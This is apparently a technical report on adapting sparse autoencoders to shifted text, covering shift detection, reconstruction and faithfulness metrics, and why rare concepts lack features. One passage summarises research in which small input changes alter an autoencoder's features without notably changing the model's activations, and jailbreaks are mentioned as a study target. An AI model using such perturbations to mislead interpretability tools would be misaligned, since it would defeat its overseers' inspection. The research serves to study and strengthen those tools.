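# Adapting sparse autoencoders to adversarial, specialised and later-dated text

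## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what counts as a shift in its text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, drawn from the thousands or millions it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because a person can often name these directions but can seldom name the raw numbers inside the model.

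An SAE learns its directions from training text, usually ordinary web text, but people then want to use it on other kinds of text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models. The researchers first trained them on text from the same distribution as the models' pretraining data. Their intended uses include detecting hallucinations and studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Jailbreaks differ from typical web text, so an SAE that describes the model well on web text may describe it poorly on jailbreaks.

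### Activations, features and the dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation. An activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 2,048 in Pythia-1.4B.

A single number in the list rarely corresponds to one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explain this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. This can work if only a few of the concepts are present at once. An SAE is meant to recover these directions.

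It has two halves. The encoder takes the activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder adds the features back up:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together are the dictionary. W_enc and the two b terms (the biases) are also learned, and σ is a function that switches most features off. There are many more features than dimensions. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 times as many features as dimensions, or 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small.

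Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(z) is a penalty for using too many features, and λ sets its weight. Training minimises the average of L over activations from the training text only. Researchers commonly use large text collections such as OpenWebText or the Pile, and training favours dictionary directions that reduce the error on that text. It does not favour a direction that would be useful only on Russian legal documents if the training text contains none.

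### Three ways to keep features off

SAEs differ mostly in σ and S.

The SAE of Bricken and colleagues uses a ReLU, which sets negative strengths to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths. It is easy to train, but the penalty depends on how strong each feature is as well as whether it is active, so it pulls every strength down and damages the reconstruction. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the encoder's outputs and enlarging the decoder's directions to match, so researchers usually hold every decoder direction to length one.

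*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Instead, a Top-K rule keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. K can be chosen directly, whereas λ needs tuning. Gao and colleagues used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed using JumpReLU in SAEs. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ, leaving strengths above θ unchanged and setting those below it to zero. The encoder's output for an absent feature is often small but positive, and a ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them but also makes the SAE underestimate the feature when it is present. A threshold removes the false positives without causing this underestimate. The penalty here is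 L0, the number of active features.

Learning θ is difficult because a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on a given activation, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the average loss would change, using the activations that fall close to the threshold. Training settles where switching off a borderline feature would increase reconstruction error by about as much as it reduces the penalty. That balance holds for the borderline cases in the training text, and other text has different ones.

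A Top-K SAE activates K features per token on any text, so a user can't detect a shift from the number of active features. With fixed thresholds, that number can change. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web text. They used a Top-K rule that averages 50 features per token over a batch, then converted the rule to fixed thresholds. The SAE activated 50 features per token on general text, 47 on chemistry and 57 on Russian.

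### A dictionary with three features

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and an SAE for it has three features, with directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

The biases are zero. The encoder measures how far the activation points along each direction, and a Top-K rule with K = 1 keeps only the largest of these strengths.

For a familiar activation, x = (3, 4), the encoder computes strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The rule keeps the 5. The reconstruction is then 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the error is zero.

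An unfamiliar activation of the same length, x = (4, −3), has strengths 4, −3 and 0. The rule keeps only the 4, so the reconstruction is (4, 0). The squared error is 9, which is 36% of the activation's squared length of 25.

A larger K would not help, because strengths cannot be negative and none of the three directions has a negative second number, so no sum of them reaches −3. The dictionary is large enough to span the plane, since d₁ and d₂ do that by themselves if negative strengths are allowed. A real dictionary, with its thousands of spare directions, can likewise span the whole activation space and still fail, because reconstruction requires a *short* sum with positive strengths that lands near the activation. In this example, a fourth feature along (0.8, −0.6) would reconstruct the unfamiliar vector exactly and stay at zero on the familiar one.

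The features alone don't show that anything is missing, because feature 1 is active at strength 4, which is an ordinary value. The missing part can be detected only by comparing x̂ with x, or by checking what the model does when x̂ replaces x.

### Transcoders

Some of the best evidence on shifted text comes from a relative of the SAE. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that processes every token separately. A transcoder takes the *input* of that block and reconstructs its *output*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same two equations as for a ReLU SAE, with x now the MLP's input, and change the target in the loss:

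L = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

An SAE describes a state, whereas a transcoder describes a step of computation. An advantage of transcoders is that one feature's influence on a later one at the same token, ignoring routes through attention, is the product of two factors. The first is how strongly the earlier feature activates on the given text. The second is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction, which is the same for all text. Transcoder features also seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, they found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Although the dot product is fixed, a shift in the text can still make it a poor guide to the model, because it describes the model only where the transcoder still matches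 the MLP.

### Adversarial, domain and temporal shift

Text that resembles an SAE's training text is in-distribution. Text from a different distribution is shifted, or out-of-distribution, and an SAE applied to it unchanged is unadapted. This report covers three kinds of shifted text, namely adversarial, specialised and later-dated text.

**Adversarial** text is written to make a system fail, and that system can be the language model or the SAE. Lim and colleagues use HaluEval, a set of prompts that induce hallucinations in the language model. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the SAE instead. They searched for tiny changes to the input that alter the SAE's features, and in most scenarios they found changes that did so without notably affecting the model's own activations. A prompt aimed at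 the model, by contrast, can produce unusual activations.

**Domain shift** is a change in the text's subject or language. Lim and colleagues use financial filings from the EDGAR database. Koriagin and colleagues use chemistry texts, United Nations debates, and general Russian text.

**Temporal** shift is a change in when the text was written. The problem is older than SAEs. *Mind the Gap* (2021) criticised most language-model benchmarks for not separating past training text from future test text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models generalise best between nearby years, and that generalising from past training text to future text is harder than the reverse. Both results concern language models. For an SAE, the shift can be measured from the date of the SAE's training text or from the date of the model's. Lim and colleagues use the model's date and test on web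 text from after its pretraining cutoff.

The three kinds of shift overlap. A chemistry paper from this year is both a domain shift and a temporal shift for an SAE trained on old web pages. The kind of shift also does not determine its size. In both models that Lim and colleagues measured, the later web text changed the activations least, and the filings and the hallucination prompts changed them more.

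### Unfamiliar to the SAE, unfamiliar to the model, or a different model

An SAE can describe a model badly for reasons unrelated to its own training text, and these reasons are easy to confuse.

When Koriagin and colleagues replaced Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the cross-entropy (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) was 4.716 on Russian text. It fell to 2.060 after they added 1,024 features trained on Russian. Qwen itself hadn't changed, so the original SAE's reconstruction errors accounted for most of the 4.716, and Qwen was much better at predicting Russian than it appeared to be with that SAE in place.

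Text can also be unfamiliar to the *language model*, which then predicts badly even with its original activations in place. An SAE can't fix this and shouldn't, because its job is to describe what the model computes, even when the model is hallucinating. How well the text fits the model still matters for training an SAE. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training on text that matches the model's own distribution, which it obtains by having the model generate freely from only the beginning-of-sequence token. Later-dated text may well be unfamiliar to both the model and the SAE, which makes it the hardest case to diagnose.

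Finally, the *model* may change while the text stays the same. Developers fine-tune models into chat assistants or delete some of their weights to save memory. An SAE trained before the change often still fits, but it may not. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) moved SAEs between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B with almost no loss, after excluding the fewer than 1% of activations that are unusually large. Gemma v1 2B was the exception, and its base and chat weights are unusually far apart. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports successful transfer at every layer tested except the deepest for a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. The effect of deleting weights depends on the method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, and the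 share of variation that the SAE failed to explain rose from 0.011 to 0.024 with a careful method (Wanda) and to 0.077 with the crude method of deleting the smallest weights.

Kissane and colleagues also ran a small test that separates the effect of changing the text from that of changing the model. They had the chat version of Mistral answer about 50 instructions and applied both SAEs to the resulting text. Both SAEs, even the one trained on the chat model, reconstructed this text worse than they reconstructed the Pile, whereas changing the model had made little difference.

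The model and the text often change together. The chat SAEs of McDougall and colleagues, for example, start from the base model's SAEs and continue training on a different model's activations and on chat text, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which change mattered. A clean experiment holds one of them fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) freezes the SAE, fine-tunes the model, and treats any change in the features as a change in the model. Work on shifted text freezes the model and varies the text. From here on, adaptation means adapting the SAE to new text with the model's weights fixed.

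### Four families of remedy

Retraining discards the old SAE and trains a new one on the new text. Fine-tuning continues training the old SAE on the new text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this in *Decoding Dark Matter*, using passages retrieved for their relevance to physics or toxic language. Koriagin and colleagues use boosting, which leaves the old SAE unchanged, trains a second one on whatever the first fails to reconstruct, and adds the two outputs. Lim and colleagues propose geometric realignment, which keeps the encoder and computes new decoder directions from a sample of about 2,000 activations, without gradient training.

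## Measuring how well a sparse autoencoder works on new text

Each of these remedies takes effort and can make an SAE worse, so a user should first find out whether the unadapted SAE has a problem. The easiest check is whether the text is shifted at all. The user can then check the reconstruction, the model's predictions, the influence of the top features and the features' labels, because an SAE can pass one of these checks and fail the next.

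### Detecting that the text is shifted

Someone who applies an SAE to Russian text knows that the text is shifted, but they may not know whether a stream of incoming prompts is. Two methods from 2026 use SAE features to detect such shifts.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, give each activation an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

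Here s is the SAE's median squared error on its training text, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. The first term is large when the reconstruction is bad, and the second is large when rare features are active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on a tenth of the training examples has a weight of 2.2, and one active on a thousandth has a weight of 6.9.

To be sure which text was unfamiliar, they trained a small version of GPT-2 and its SAEs on the same simple, typo-free stories, then added typos to some of the text. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random shifted example a higher score than a random ordinary one (guessing gives 0.5).

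| Detector | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the centre of the training activations, relative to their spread. It performs almost as well as the energy score without needing an SAE, so the SAE adds only a little here.

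A user can set the alarm's threshold from training text alone. A threshold two standard deviations above the training mean correctly classified 97.7% of the clean samples and 99.8% of those with typos in 80% of words. However, the best threshold depends on the shift, so a user can't tune it before knowing what the shift is.

The method has two other limits. Suresh and colleagues tested it only on SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, because it needs the number of active features to vary, and a Top-K rule fixes that number. The typos were also unfamiliar to both the SAE and the language model, so a high score doesn't show which of the two is performing poorly.

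In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) instead track which features follow which from layer to layer. They ran text through Gemma-2 2B and 9B with an SAE at each layer, averaged each feature's strength over the text, dropped features that are common in all text, and kept the ten strongest. Using texts from a chosen domain, they counted how often feature i in one layer occurred with feature j in the next, and converted the counts into probabilities p(j | i). A new text's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its feature pairs, so pairs that are unusual for the domain raise the score.

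Shaheen and Mendelson compared this with a likelihood ratio, which involves fine-tuning a copy of the model on the domain and comparing the probabilities the original and the copy assign to the text. With newsgroup posts as the domain, the smaller model's features gave AUROCs from 0.917 (film reviews) to 0.985, whereas the likelihood ratio reached at least 0.998 on every dataset. The features did better at separating one news topic from the other three, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the likelihood ratio. The features did worse on CLINC150, a set of user requests with 150 different intents (0.739 compared with 0.866). Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the features being coarser than the intents, so that many different requests activate the same features.

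In these tests, the user picks the reference domain, which need not resemble the SAE's training text. A user could build the table of pairs from the training text instead, but the CLINC150 result suggests the method would struggle with a reference as varied as the web.

Neither detector shows whether the SAE describes the flagged text badly. For that, a user has to compare x̂ with x.

### Explained variance and L0

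Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over tokens. A perfect SAE scores 1, and an SAE that does no better than the constant guess scores 0.

Explained variance on shifted text depends on which text x̄ is averaged over. Suppose the shift moves every activation by the same amount in one direction. If x̄ is still the average over the training text, the denominator grows, and explained variance can rise even though the SAE's error hasn't fallen. A paper should therefore state which average it uses.

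A more serious problem comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of all variance lay along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then approximately

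unexplained share overall = (1 − w) × unexplained share in all other directions

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Under the formula, a change in w alone can also make the overall figure misleading. Suppose an SAE leaves 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained on two texts, but w is 0.999 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The overall unexplained share is then 0.03% on the first text and 0.3% on the second, so the SAE looks ten times worse on the second even though it does equally well outside the dominant direction on both.

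The fix is to compute explained variance a second time with the dominant direction projected out of both x and x̂. Dropping the few tokens with extreme activations can also work. For the released Qwen Scope SAEs, the two versions of the unexplained share differed by a factor of 92 to 220, but they almost agreed after Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations.

L0 is the average number of active features:

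L0 = E[number of features with zᵢ > 0]

L0, the number of active features per token, should be reported alongside explained variance because an SAE can usually reconstruct more by using more features. L0 doesn't show whether the active features are the right ones, and it can rise or fall when the type of text changes. Suresh and colleagues found up to 30% more active features in text full of typos. On chemistry, the unadapted Qwen SAE of Koriagin and colleagues used slightly fewer features than on general text, but its explained variance fell from 0.719 to 0.571, a problem that L0 alone would not have revealed.

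### Cross-entropy change

An SAE can miss much of the variance without missing anything the model needs, or miss a small part that matters a great deal. Cross-entropy change tests this by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation:

cross-entropy change = CE(x̂) − CE(x)

A value of zero means the replacement does not change the average loss. Some predictions may still get worse while others get better, so the spread across tokens is worth reporting too.

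The subtraction is essential for comparing texts. Koriagin and colleagues' unadapted SAE had a cross-entropy of 2.385 on general text and 0.935 on chemistry, which makes chemistry look easier for the SAE, although explained variance was much lower there. They describe the metric as a change in cross-entropy, but values this large on ordinary web text look like the raw loss, CE(x̂). Raw loss depends mostly on how predictable the text is, and their chemistry text may be very predictable.

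Raw loss can still rank two SAEs on the *same* text, because CE(x) is then the same for both and cancels out. Percentage changes in raw loss are still misleading, however. Suppose the model's own loss on some text is 0.80, and an adaptation lowers the loss with the SAE in place from 1.00 to 0.90. The raw loss has fallen by only 10%, but the loss added by the SAE has halved from 0.20 to 0.10.

Next-token loss may also be the wrong test for a particular use of an SAE. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) used SAEs to study how different ways of adapting a model to a task change its internal states. It first checked how replacing one state with its SAE reconstruction affected the task's outputs, and agreement with the original outputs ranged from 0.873 to 0.975. In early layers, however, the SAE's error was larger than the difference between states that the researchers wanted to explain, so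 they restricted that analysis to late layers.

### Removing the top features

People usually explain a prediction by pointing to a few features, so they need to know whether those features produce it. Normalised comprehensiveness, as Lim and colleagues define it, works with the logit of the target token, which is the model's raw score for that token before it turns scores into probabilities:

normalised comprehensiveness = (ℓ_full − ℓ_removed) / |ℓ_full − ℓ_empty|

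Here ℓ_full is the logit with the full reconstruction, ℓ_removed is the logit with the top 32 features set to zero, and ℓ_empty is the logit with all features set to zero.

Suppose the logit is 12 with the full reconstruction and 4 with the empty one, so all the features together add 8. If removing the top 32 features lowers the logit to 5, the score is (12 − 5) / 8 = 0.875, which means those 32 features account for most of the effect.

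If removing them leaves a logit of 3, the score is (12 − 3) / 8 = 1.125. The logit is then lower than it would be with no features at all, because the remaining features together reduce it. Scores above 1 are common. Lim and colleagues' unadapted SAE for Pythia-1.4B scored between 1.4 and 1.7 on all three kinds of shifted text.

A score above 1 shows only that the other features lower the predicted token's logit, so 1.125 is not necessarily better than 0.875, although Lim and colleagues treat higher as better. The other features may have this effect because something in the model itself lowers that token's logit, or because the dictionary is wrong. The score also ignores the original activation. If the model's true logit were 20, the full reconstruction would be far off, but the score would still be 0.875 or 1.125. When Lim and colleagues varied the amount of data for their realignment method,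 the setting with the highest normalised comprehensiveness (1.034) also had the largest cross-entropy change (0.0383, against 0.0014 at their chosen setting).

Delisle and Tan found another way that removing a feature can exaggerate its importance. In a Top-K SAE, several features often combine to rebuild the dominant direction. The parts of these features that point in other directions cancel out, so removing one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the prediction. Which features do this depends largely on chance during training. In five models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features, depending on the model, had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Lim and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, though at other layers, so this effect may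 explain some of their high scores. A simple precaution is to leave out of the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. With those features left out, 77.5% to 96% of the top 50 had a counterpart in the second SAE.

The choice of 32 features is arbitrary, so Lim and colleagues also report nAOPC, which averages the same score over removals of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. If these removals leave logits of 11, 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 in the example above, the drops add up to 39, and nAOPC is 39 / (8 × 8) = 0.61. An SAE scores higher if the effect is concentrated in its first few features. The largest removals may not help compare SAEs. If only 64 features are active on a token, removing 64 or 128 features gives the empty reconstruction, and the score is 1 for any SAE whose features raise the logit.

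Both scores divide by the difference between ℓ_full and ℓ_empty, so they can become very large when the two are nearly equal. Lim and colleagues therefore discard examples where the difference is below 0.1. An example with a difference of 0.2 is still kept, and a drop of 2 in the numerator then gives a score of 10. Adding one such prompt to 99 that score 0.875 raises the average to 0.97. Reporting the median, and the share of examples discarded from each text, would reveal this distortion.

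They also test only the last token of each prompt. This works when the prompt is a question and the answer comes next. In a long document, the last token is an arbitrary choice, and testing only there can miss a failure on a technical term or a new name in the middle.

### Whether the labels still fit

All these measurements treat a feature as a strength and a direction. People read it through its label, which a language model usually writes after seeing passages that activate the feature. In a detection test, a second model reads the label and some new passages and judges which of them activate the feature. Fuzzing is more precise. It marks some of the tokens in each passage, and the second model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. One common score for either test is balanced accuracy:

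label score = ½ × (share of true cases accepted + share of false cases rejected)

Random guessing scores 0.5. The result depends on which passages serve as false cases. Suppose a feature responds to the names of solvents and its label is "chemistry". The label does well against random web pages, few of which are about chemistry, but it can't distinguish the true cases from other passages in chemistry papers, because it fits them all. Fuzzing would reveal that the label is too vague, since most of the marked words in those papers would also fit "chemistry". On specialised text, the false cases should therefore come from the same domain.

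The result also depends on which models write and judge the labels. Delisle and Tan scored the 100 most important features of an SAE for Pythia-1.4B and got an AUROC of 0.551 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral judged them. Swapping the two models gave 0.669 for the same features. A comparison between texts should therefore keep both models fixed. Even then, later-dated text may describe events that aren't in the judge's training data.

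A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well on shifted text even when its feature labels don't fit that text, so the labels need a separate test. For example, a feature labelled "recipes" might be active on laboratory procedures, because both list quantities and steps, and it might help to reconstruct those activations even though the label is wrong. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar mismatch in an image classifier. They had a model label the features from training images and then judge whether the labels of the most active features fitted new images. The labels fitted ordinary images more often than corrupted images or images of unfamiliar kinds of object, and the gap was wider in later layers. The equivalent test for text is to write the labels from training text and score them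 on shifted text.

### A minimum protocol

Most of these numbers mean little without the same number for held-out training text, which comes from the same source as the training text but which the SAE has never seen. Lim and colleagues' results for their unadapted SAEs and transcoders show why:

| Measurement | Held-out training text | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
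| Normalised comprehensiveness, GPT-2 transcoder | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness, Pythia-1.4B transcoder | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness, Pythia-1.4B SAE | 1.438 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |
| Size of cross-entropy change, Pythia-1.4B SAE | 0.0246 | 0.0216 | 0.0170 | 0.0252 |

In seven of the nine comparisons, normalised comprehensiveness is higher on shifted text than on held-out training text. It is more likely that the score also depends on the text itself, for example on how strongly a few features determine the last token, than that the shift made the features more faithful. Only the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts shows a large drop. Differences as small as that between 1.011 and 1.017 can't be interpreted without knowing how much the score varies between samples of the same text.

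A minimum protocol follows from this:

1. Take held-out training text and shifted text, and keep both separate from any text used for adaptation. Match the lengths of the documents. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% when they excluded the first token of each document, so a collection of short documents can have a different explained variance for that reason alone.
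2. On both texts, report explained variance with and without the dominant direction, L0, the model's own cross-entropy and the cross-entropy change. Anyone who plans to interpret single features should add normalised comprehensiveness and label scores.
3. Measure the spread within each text by redrawing whole documents at random many times and recomputing every score. Delisle and Tan did this 1,000 times with 75 articles. Redrawing single tokens would understate the spread, because tokens from one document resemble each other. A gap between the two texts counts as evidence of a problem only if it is clearly larger than the spread within each.
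4. To judge an adaptation, score the adapted SAE on both texts as well, which also reveals forgetting. Then apply the same method to a sample of training text, as Lim and colleagues did with theirs. It raised the GPT-2 transcoder's normalised comprehensiveness from 1.011 to 1.109 with no shift to repair, so a gain of that size on shifted text need not mean that the method has repaired anything.

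## Missing features and misaligned directions as causes of failure

Researchers have proposed two reasons why an SAE might do worse on shifted text than on held-out training text. The SAE may lack a feature for a concept that was rare in its training text, or the shifted activations may lie mostly along directions other than those the dictionary mainly covers. The scores alone don't show which cause is responsible, but the remedy depends on it. Adding new features should fix the first problem, whereas turning the existing decoder directions might be enough to fix the second.

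### Concepts too rare to get a feature

The main evidence for missing features comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

To find out which concepts get a feature, they took 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods from each category and estimated how often each name appeared in the SAE's training text. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was similar across the categories, and it fell as the dictionary grew:

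frequency for an even chance ≈ 1 / (number of live features)

A feature is live if it activates at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the largest SAE's features did not, which left about 12 million live ones. That SAE's threshold was therefore slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens.

This is the source of the often-repeated claim that a concept seen once in a billion tokens may need a billion-feature SAE, which Muhamed and colleagues give as a reason for training specialised SAEs. The original claim is narrower because it counts only live features. If 65% of features were dead again, a billion live ones would require nearly 3 billion in total. The claim is also only about features dedicated to a single concept. An SAE without a feature for New York City can still represent the city by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", so the missing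 feature may do little harm to the reconstruction, but there is no New York City feature for a person to label. The claim also extrapolates to a dictionary more than 80 times as large as the largest one tested.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, reached a similar conclusion from a rougher estimate in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The largest SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, most of them too rare for current methods to find.

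A wider dictionary covers rarer concepts, but the number of concepts covered may grow more slowly than the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers concepts that vary continuously, so that one concept can take up many features, each of which reduces the error a little more. If the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n features leave an error on it proportional to n^−β, the allocation that minimises total error gives that concept a number of features proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). Concepts for which this number falls below about one are not covered. If β is smaller than α, a dictionary of N features covers a number of concepts proportional to N^(1/γ). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary 16 times as wide covers only 8 times as many concepts.

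Rare features are also slow to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyses Adam, the usual training algorithm, in a simplified setting where the correct feature strengths are already known. If the i-th most common of K features has a frequency proportional to 1/i, the fastest part of learning is at least √K times as fast as the slowest, or at least 128 times as fast for 16,384 features. An SAE may therefore have room for a rare feature and still not learn it in an ordinary training run.

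These frequencies refer to the SAE's training text, so changing that text is another way to cover a rare concept. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of web text might appear once in 10,000 tokens of a specialised collection. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary with about 10,000 live features would then have an even chance of including it.

Muhamed and colleagues found evidence for this. They fine-tuned one SAE on general web text and another on web passages retrieved for their relevance to physics. They then checked whether each token in a set of physics papers was among the ten tokens that some feature promotes most strongly. With about 100 features active per token in both SAEs, the one fine-tuned on physics covered a much larger share of the rare tokens. In the Anthropic experiment, the SAE's training text resembled the model's own, so a concept might have lacked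 a feature because Sonnet itself had barely learned it. Muhamed and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same model for both SAEs, so the difference came from the fine-tuning text.

### The active subspace and the faithfulness gap

Lim and colleagues propose the second cause, and they describe it with the second-moment matrix of the activations:

M = E[x xᵀ]

E is the average over a given kind of text. For any unit vector u, uᵀMu is the average squared component of the activations along u, called the energy in that direction. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, ordered so that the first has the most energy of any direction, the second has the most of any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are these energies, where d is the number of dimensions. M is computed without subtracting the average activation, so it changes when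 either that average or the spread around it changes.

The active subspace is the span of the top r eigenvectors. Lim and colleagues compare it with the r-dimensional subspace that the dictionary mainly covers, which they take to be the span of the top r left singular vectors of W_dec. The squared components of the decoder directions have the largest sums along these vectors.

Let Π_shift be the matrix that projects an activation onto the active subspace of the shifted text, and let Π_dec do the same for the dictionary's subspace. The faithfulness gap is the distance between them:

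Δ = ‖Π_shift − Π_dec‖_F

The subscript F means the square root of the sum of squared entries. If θ₁, …, θ_r are the angles between the two subspaces, then Δ² = 2(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_r). The gap Δ is zero if the subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are perpendicular.

Lim and colleagues define the active subspace only by energy, not by effect on the model's output. A direction can have a lot of energy and little effect on predictions, or the reverse, so the subspace may not match their description of it as the directions that the model "actively uses".

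### Propositions 1 and 2

Both propositions depend on an eigengap, γ = λ_r − λ_(r+1), the difference in energy between the last direction inside the active subspace and the first one outside it. If the two energies are equal, the choice between the directions is arbitrary, and a tiny change in the text can swap them.

Proposition 1 limits how far the active subspace can move. If the training text has an eigengap γ_train above zero, then

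‖Π_shift − Π_train‖_F ≤ (2 / γ_train) ‖M_shift − M_train‖_F

The norm on the right is the second-moment shift. A given shift can move the subspace further when the eigengap is small. The inequality is a form of the Davis–Kahan theorem, which describes how eigenvectors respond to changes in a matrix. The classical version requires a separation between eigenvalues of the two different matrices, which is awkward to check. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) showed in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* that an eigengap in one matrix is enough.

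Proposition 1 concerns the active subspace of the training text. It applies to the dictionary only if Π_dec is close to Π_train, which Lim and colleagues assume for a well-trained SAE. If they are not close, their initial distance can add to the gap.

Proposition 2 connects the gap to a loss. The projection loss of a subspace is the average squared length of what remains after projecting shifted activations onto it:

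L(Π) = E‖x − Πx‖²

Among all r-dimensional subspaces, Π_shift has the smallest loss, and no change to the dictionary can reduce the loss below that. The excess loss is L(Π_dec) − L(Π_shift). If the shifted text has an eigengap γ_shift above zero, then

(γ_shift / 2) Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d) / 2) Δ²

where the eigenvalues are those of the shifted text. Both subspaces have r dimensions, so whatever the dictionary misses inside the active subspace, it covers an equal amount outside. Each unit of this exchange gives up an energy of at least λ_r for one of at most λ_(r+1), so it costs at least γ_shift. It can't cost more than λ₁ − λ_d. The total amount exchanged is Δ²/2, which gives the two bounds. Together with Proposition 1, the upper bound implies that the excess loss from using the training text's active subspace grows at most with the square of the second-moment shift.

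These bounds can be very far apart. Suppose λ₁ is 1,000, λ_64 is 0.50, λ_65 is 0.49 and λ_d is almost zero. With r = 64 and a gap of 1, the excess loss can be anywhere between 0.005 and 500. Such a spectrum is plausible because Delisle and Tan found that a single direction often holds most of the variance in a language model's activations.

### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two dimensions and r is 1. On training text, the energy is 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, and the dictionary mainly covers the horizontal axis. On shifted text, the energies are still 4 and 1, but both directions have rotated by 30 degrees.

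The gap is √2 × sin 30° = 0.707. The total energy is 5, and projecting onto the horizontal axis keeps 4 cos² 30° + sin² 30° = 3.25 of it, so the loss is 1.75. The best possible line keeps 4 and loses 1, so the excess loss is 0.75. Because there are only two eigenvalues, both bounds in Proposition 2 equal this value, (3 / 2) × 0.5 = 0.75.

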